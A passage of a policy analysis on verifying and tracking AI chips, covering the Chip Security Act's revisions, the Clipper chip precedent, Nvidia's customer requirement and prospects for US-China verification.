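The opposing argument is that a rival will never accept a feature that was first used against it. TRT World reported that Chinese regulators cited mere calls for tracking when they summoned Nvidia over the H20. Years of actual enforcement could therefore make any later American offer of "verification" hardware look like further enforcement.

US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said chip export controls were not part of the proposed AI talks with China, according to Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*. As long as export controls stay off the agenda, American negotiators can't offer China better access to chips in return for accepting verification features.

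Technology used for military advantage can later help verify arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union first used spy satellites to find each other's missiles and choose targets. In 1972 they agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites when these were checking compliance with their arms agreements. However, each side operated its own satellites and didn't have to trust equipment built by its rival. The precedent therefore supports monitoring devices that each government supplies itself more than it supports governance features in American chips.

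Some Chinese researchers are also still willing to discuss the subject. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western authors, appeared five days after the latest US export rule took effect. It covers verification through computing infrastructure, outside oversight and technical proofs, and discusses how the two countries could do research that both would trust. The paper does not bind either government. The idea of verification through chips isn't solely American. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising areas for verification and lists hardware changes among the options.

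Both arguments can be partly right, so the question is which effect is larger. Let $r$ be the chance that the technology is ready when governments want an agreement, and $a$ the chance that the rival accepts it if it is ready. The chance of having something usable is $r \times a$. If export enforcement changes these chances from $r_0$ and $a_0$ to $r_1$ and $a_1$, it helps only if

$$\frac{r_1}{r_0} > \frac{a_0}{a_1}.$$

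Suppose, with invented numbers, that readiness ($r$) is 30% and acceptance ($a$) is 40% without export enforcement. Multiplying them gives a 12% chance. If location checks raised readiness to 45% and lowered acceptance to 32%, the chance would rise to about 14%. If an American off-switch doubled readiness to 60% but cut acceptance to 10%, the chance would fall to 6%.

The United States could make location checks less objectionable by also applying them to its own data centers. China could then no longer say that Washington was imposing them only on chips abroad. This would cost little where the chips already support the software, though American owners would also have to deal with false alarms. The checks would still reveal only location, and one government would still control them.

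## Whether governments can mandate these features

The US government has tried before to spread a chip with built-in government access. In April 1993, the White House announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls, but hardly anyone bought it.

Each Clipper chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies each kept half of it. During a call, the chip sent a short block of data containing that call's key, encrypted with the chip's own key. Investigators who recorded the call could get both halves from the agencies, decrypt the block and use the call's key to decrypt the conversation.

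Civil liberties groups, cryptographers and much of the computer industry opposed the plan. They objected to the government holding the keys, and to an encryption method that the National Security Agency kept classified, so outside experts couldn't test it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, published a flaw he had found. The receiving chip tested the block with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could try random blocks until the chip accepted one, and then make an encrypted call that investigators couldn't unlock.

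The Justice Department was the only large buyer of Clipper phones, and the project was dead by 1996.

But Clipper was voluntary, so its failure doesn't show that a compulsory feature would fail. The government hoped that its own purchases and easier export terms would make the chip a standard. It then tried a trade much like the one CNAS later proposed for AI chips. From the end of 1996, companies could export somewhat stronger encryption if they committed to building products that let the authorities recover keys. The government dropped that condition two years later and lifted most limits on encryption exports in 2000. By then, people around the world could download strong encryption for free.

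### How conditions differ today

CAIS Action Fund gives three reasons why a location check would not be a new Clipper chip: the check needs only software, it can't read a customer's data, and companies would run it openly, whereas Clipper was a secret government program. The first two reasons are sound, but the third overstates Clipper's secrecy. The White House promoted the chip publicly and kept only its encryption method secret.

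A bigger difference is that any programmer can copy an encryption method, but a buyer who dislikes a governance feature can't make their own H100 without it. The Commerce Department also has broad power to block or allow exports of advanced chips without asking Congress, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains. In the 1990s, no law stopped Americans from using whatever encryption they liked within the United States.

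The flaw Blaze found let people keep the encryption while avoiding the surveillance. Similarly, a smuggler today who fakes a chip's location still has a chip that runs just as fast.

These differences make it easier to require chips to report their location. They help less with three more ambitious goals: making chips report how people use them, making chips enforce limits, and getting many countries to adopt one standard. Reporting use is more like the Clipper chip, because it exposes something about the customer's work.

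### The Chip Security Act, from 180 days to a year

The Chip Security Act began with a more ambitious plan from Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist. He told Reuters that he wanted regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for stopping unlicensed ones from starting up. Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the bill on May 15, 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill required tracking, but it called only for a study of ways to interfere with smuggled chips.

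The original text of the *Chip Security Act* (Huizenga, 2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, is the lead sponsor in the House. A July 2025 draft on the House Rules Committee's website already counted on-site audits as a security mechanism. In August, Huizenga tried to attach the bill, with a one-year deadline, to other legislation (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*), but it did not become law that year.

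On March 20, 2026, the lead sponsors asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to start on some of the bill's measures without waiting for Congress, according to Senator Tom Cotton's office (2026). Six days later the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). The committee's version also had a one-year deadline.

In June, Huizenga (2026) offered a revised text in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, apparently for the House defense bill. The revised text differs a good deal from the May 2025 bill.

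| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year |
| What satisfies it | Location verification | A location check, audits, attestations or another method Commerce accepts |
| Reports of suspected diversion | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |
| Study of ways to verify what a chip is computing | Required | Not mentioned |
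| Study of ways to alter smuggled chips' function | Required | Not mentioned |
| Stronger mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |
| Waiver | None | Yes, under strict conditions |

Some of these changes came late. The committee text that Rehman quotes still required the final rule to include a duty to report suspected diversion, but three months later the duty had become optional.

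As in the committee's version, a security mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or periodic audits, so the act would not necessarily require anything new in a chip. BIS could let the Malaysian company from the earlier examples comply by showing an inspector 60 of its 10,000 chips every few months. An American cloud company with a data center in the same city could comply by certifying that it had kept continuous control of its chips. The act would mainly require companies to show, by some reliable method, that nobody has diverted the chips, rather than require governance features.

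Commerce would also have to choose methods that were feasible when the act became law, so the first rule couldn't depend on unfinished research. If the act were enacted in December 2026, Commerce would have to report to Congress around July 2027, propose a rule around September and issue a final rule by December. A stronger second round of requirements might not arrive until the end of 2030.

The Commerce Department could waive the requirements if they hurt American competitiveness and national security, and if its other export powers had not dealt with the spread of foreign chips that lacked such checks. It would have to send Congress a quantitative analysis 30 days before doing so. If Huawei's exports grew quickly, Nvidia would have strong grounds to ask for a waiver.

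*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, reports that the bill entered the Senate's defense legislation in July 2026 through the manager's amendment, a package of changes that the defense bill's leaders agree on. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to approve including it in the final version. When Eastland reported this, congressional leaders had not released the final text and Congress had not passed it, but sources told Eastland that the chip bills had changed little in the negotiations. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so this one will probably become law, but nobody outside the negotiations could yet check which of the looser provisions had survived.

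### What the kill-switch clause covers

The June text includes a clause about mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing here means making a chip stop or slow down outside an approved area. CAIS Action Fund quotes the same words from an earlier version and says the act "explicitly forbids these mechanisms".

The clause doesn't clearly stop the Secretary of Commerce from requiring a kill switch under another law. Under the clause, nothing in the act may be read as directing the Secretary to require one, so an official could not claim that the act demanded it. Another clause preserves Commerce's other powers to enforce export controls. A court might read the two clauses together as a ban, but Congress could have written a ban more plainly.

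The same list covers hardware changes, so the act would not direct Commerce to require a location check that needs a physical change to the chip. This addresses most of the complaints about redesign costs.

### Supporters and opponents

Supporters of the act have different goals. CAIS Action Fund comes from the AI safety movement. FDD Action (2026), a hawkish foreign-policy group, endorsed the act the day before the committee vote as a way to keep advanced chips from China and other adversaries. *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in August three conservative groups (American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action) urged House leaders to keep the act in the defense bill to preserve American dominance in AI chips.

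Some supporters also expect to make money. GeoComply, which checks customers' locations for the betting company FanDuel and for Amazon Prime Video, was one of the six companies that wrote to congressional leaders in June 2026. NBC News noted that GeoComply and other signers would probably benefit from the new requirements. Their claim that location checks would lead to larger exports might still be right, but it deserves the same caution as a chipmaker's claim that the checks would ruin sales.

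The chip industry has mostly opposed the act. Transformer reported that in July 2025, SIA and TechNet, another trade group, asked for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before any legislation. The June 2026 text partly meets this request, with a 210-day assessment and extensive consultation before the final rule. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warned that the original bill could create new vulnerabilities and that the bill's study of further mechanisms might lead to slower chips or a kill switch. The second concern applies much less to the June text.

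SIA also called the requirements potentially infeasible, but Foster says that Nvidia, one of its members, disagreed in private. He told MIT Technology Review that when he raised technical questions, the company's representatives said "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm it. As a sponsor, Foster has an interest in the answer, but his account fits what Nvidia had already said publicly about location software.

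The White House's position has been less clear. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring, but not requiring, location verification on advanced AI chips. A year later, the administration had still not publicly stated its view of the chip bills. By late August 2026, Chalfant counted the White House among the opponents.

White House opposition had helped defeat the GAIN AI Act the year before. The act would have required chipmakers to certify that American customers had priority before they could get certain export licenses, according to Mondaq. The Senate passed it as part of its defense bill in October 2025, but Nvidia then led a successful lobbying effort, with White House support, to remove it from the final version. Senator Jim Banks, the act's sponsor, later told Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. The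 Chip Security Act got through the same stage in 2026.

### Nvidia's own requirement

Nvidia imposed its Fleet Intelligence requirement on foreign neoclouds on November 30, 2026, while the bill was still in negotiation. The announcement came the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer questions in private from three congressional committees, according to *Nvidia to introduce stricter national security and export control programs* (Moran, 2026).

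Nvidia also promised to keep checking customers' sites after delivery and to support a law authorizing the new limits on remote access to chips. It created the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to both Huang and the board, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

A chipmaker can act much faster than Congress, which had spent 18 months on the Chip Security Act. But Nvidia's requirement doesn't cover foreign universities, telephone companies and governments that run their own chips, and it doesn't apply to AMD or any other chipmaker. TechRadar reported that Nvidia had not said how it would enforce the requirement or what would happen to a customer that refused. The company could also drop the requirement once Congress lost interest.

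Investors did not seem to think the rule would seriously burden customers. Shares in IREN and Nebius, two foreign neoclouds it could affect, rose about 9% after the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but a rule that threatened those companies' business would more likely have pushed their shares down.

### The argument or the moment

Congress began supporting location checks well before the scandal. The committee vote came eight months earlier, and the bill was in the Senate's defense legislation by July. The sponsors had also weakened or removed the parts that most worried chipmakers. Some new evidence for the checks came in September, when *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, examined how well they would work and what they would cost. Infobae, relaying MIT Technology Review, says CSET found that location pings (timed messages like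 those described earlier) were the cheapest of the act's options.

Nvidia's change of position is much harder to attribute to the argument. In early October the company still described the known diversion of American chips as tiny compared with the computing power China already had. Fleet Intelligence had been generally available since May, so Nvidia could already have required it. The technology changed very little between October and the end of November, but the political pressure on Huang increased greatly.

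The scandal probably also helped the bill survive the final negotiations. Foster said it had increased his colleagues' support. The White House usually asks for changes to a defense bill at that stage, which is also when Nvidia had defeated the GAIN AI Act. In December 2026, with Huang about to testify on national television, lawmakers had little reason to do Nvidia a favor. The unanimous committee vote suggests that the bill had a reasonable chance of surviving without the scandal.

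Even if the act passed because of temporary political conditions, it could last. Congress rarely finds time to repeal a law, whereas Nvidia can change its sales terms quickly. The greater risk is that the law stays in force but achieves little. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanisms, and its officials answer to a White House that opposed the bill. They could meet every deadline by accepting yearly audits that buyers know about in advance. A later administration could require surprise visits and monthly location checks under the same law.

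### Requiring chips to report their use

Governments can already make companies report how they use computing power. In 2023, President Biden ordered AI developers to tell the government about training runs above $10^{26}$ operations. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when a model crosses its lower threshold of $10^{25}$ operations. Developers write the reports themselves under both rules, so neither needs a special chip.

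A government that doesn't trust a chip's owner would want the chip to do the reporting. Such distrust is most likely when the owner is abroad, where a mandate is also hardest to defend. A Malaysian bank might accept that Nvidia knows which city its chips are in, but object to a foreign company or government learning when it trains a model and how large the model is. The Malaysian government might also forbid the transfer of that information. Even though its mandate covers only diversion, the June text directs Commerce to allow for other countries' privacy and data-localization laws (which require some data to stay in the country).

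The June text omits the 2025 bill's phrase "workload verification methods", which had alarmed Mike Flynn of the trade group ITI. The sponsors seem to have judged this requirement too costly. Commerce could still study such methods under a general provision for "any other method", and the final text could restore the phrase. But the technology for reliably measuring a chip's work isn't ready, so a one-year deadline would be unrealistic.

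### Requiring chips to enforce limits

Foster wants to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, but the introduced bill reduced his plan to a study, and the June text removed the study and added the clause on kill switches. The 42–0 vote is therefore very weak evidence of how many members would support an off-switch. That support will become clearer if Foster introduces his planned bill on operating licenses next year.

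Congress has mandated something similar before. In 2021 it passed a law directing the US Department of Transportation to require technology in new cars that can detect a drunk driver and prevent or limit the car's operation. Critics called it a kill switch. The department missed its November 2024 deadline for a final rule, partly because it was still assessing whether the technology was accurate enough. An error that stops a car from starting leaves someone stranded, so regulators want a very low error rate before they require the feature in millions of vehicles.

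A mandate for operating licenses would face the same difficulty, since a false alarm in one chip can interrupt a training run that uses thousands of them. Chips would also have to be redesigned if the limit had to withstand an owner determined to bypass it. Congress could set a deadline five years away and fund the research in the meantime, but a later Congress might abandon the plan before any chip had the feature.

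### One standard for many countries

The Chip Security Act would reach only a small part of the world's AI computing power. According to the Center for AI Safety's figures, about 90% of capacity is either in the United States, where the June text exempts all chips, or in China. Even in the remaining 10%, the act would cover only American-controlled chips exported, re-exported or transferred after the rule takes effect. This may be enough to catch smuggling through Malaysia, but an agreement to limit AI training would have to cover the other 90% as well.

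Even allies can be hard to persuade. The MATCH Act, part of the same defense package, would tighten limits on the chipmaking tools that Dutch and Japanese companies sell to China. Its current version gives American officials time to negotiate with key allies, then directs the administration to impose the controls on foreign companies anyway. Lawmakers also softened a ban on servicing tools already in China, so that companies such as ASML could ask for US permission to service them. Washington has this influence over foreign toolmakers partly because their tools contain American technology. It has far less influence over Huawei, which has spent years replacing American parts.

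Governments could not easily use existing international bodies to mandate these features. The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates 42 countries' export controls on technology with military uses. It decides by consensus, so Russia, which is a member, can block a new control, and China does not belong to it. The arrangement also covers only exports, so it has no authority over what countries build into chips they use at home.

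A group of allies could agree on a common format for location checks without the United States or China, and Taiwanese, Korean and American companies could build to it. Customers would then face one set of tests instead of several, and no single government would have to run the servers. China would still have to adopt the standard separately for Huawei's chips, and the United States would have to accept it for chips in Virginia and Texas.
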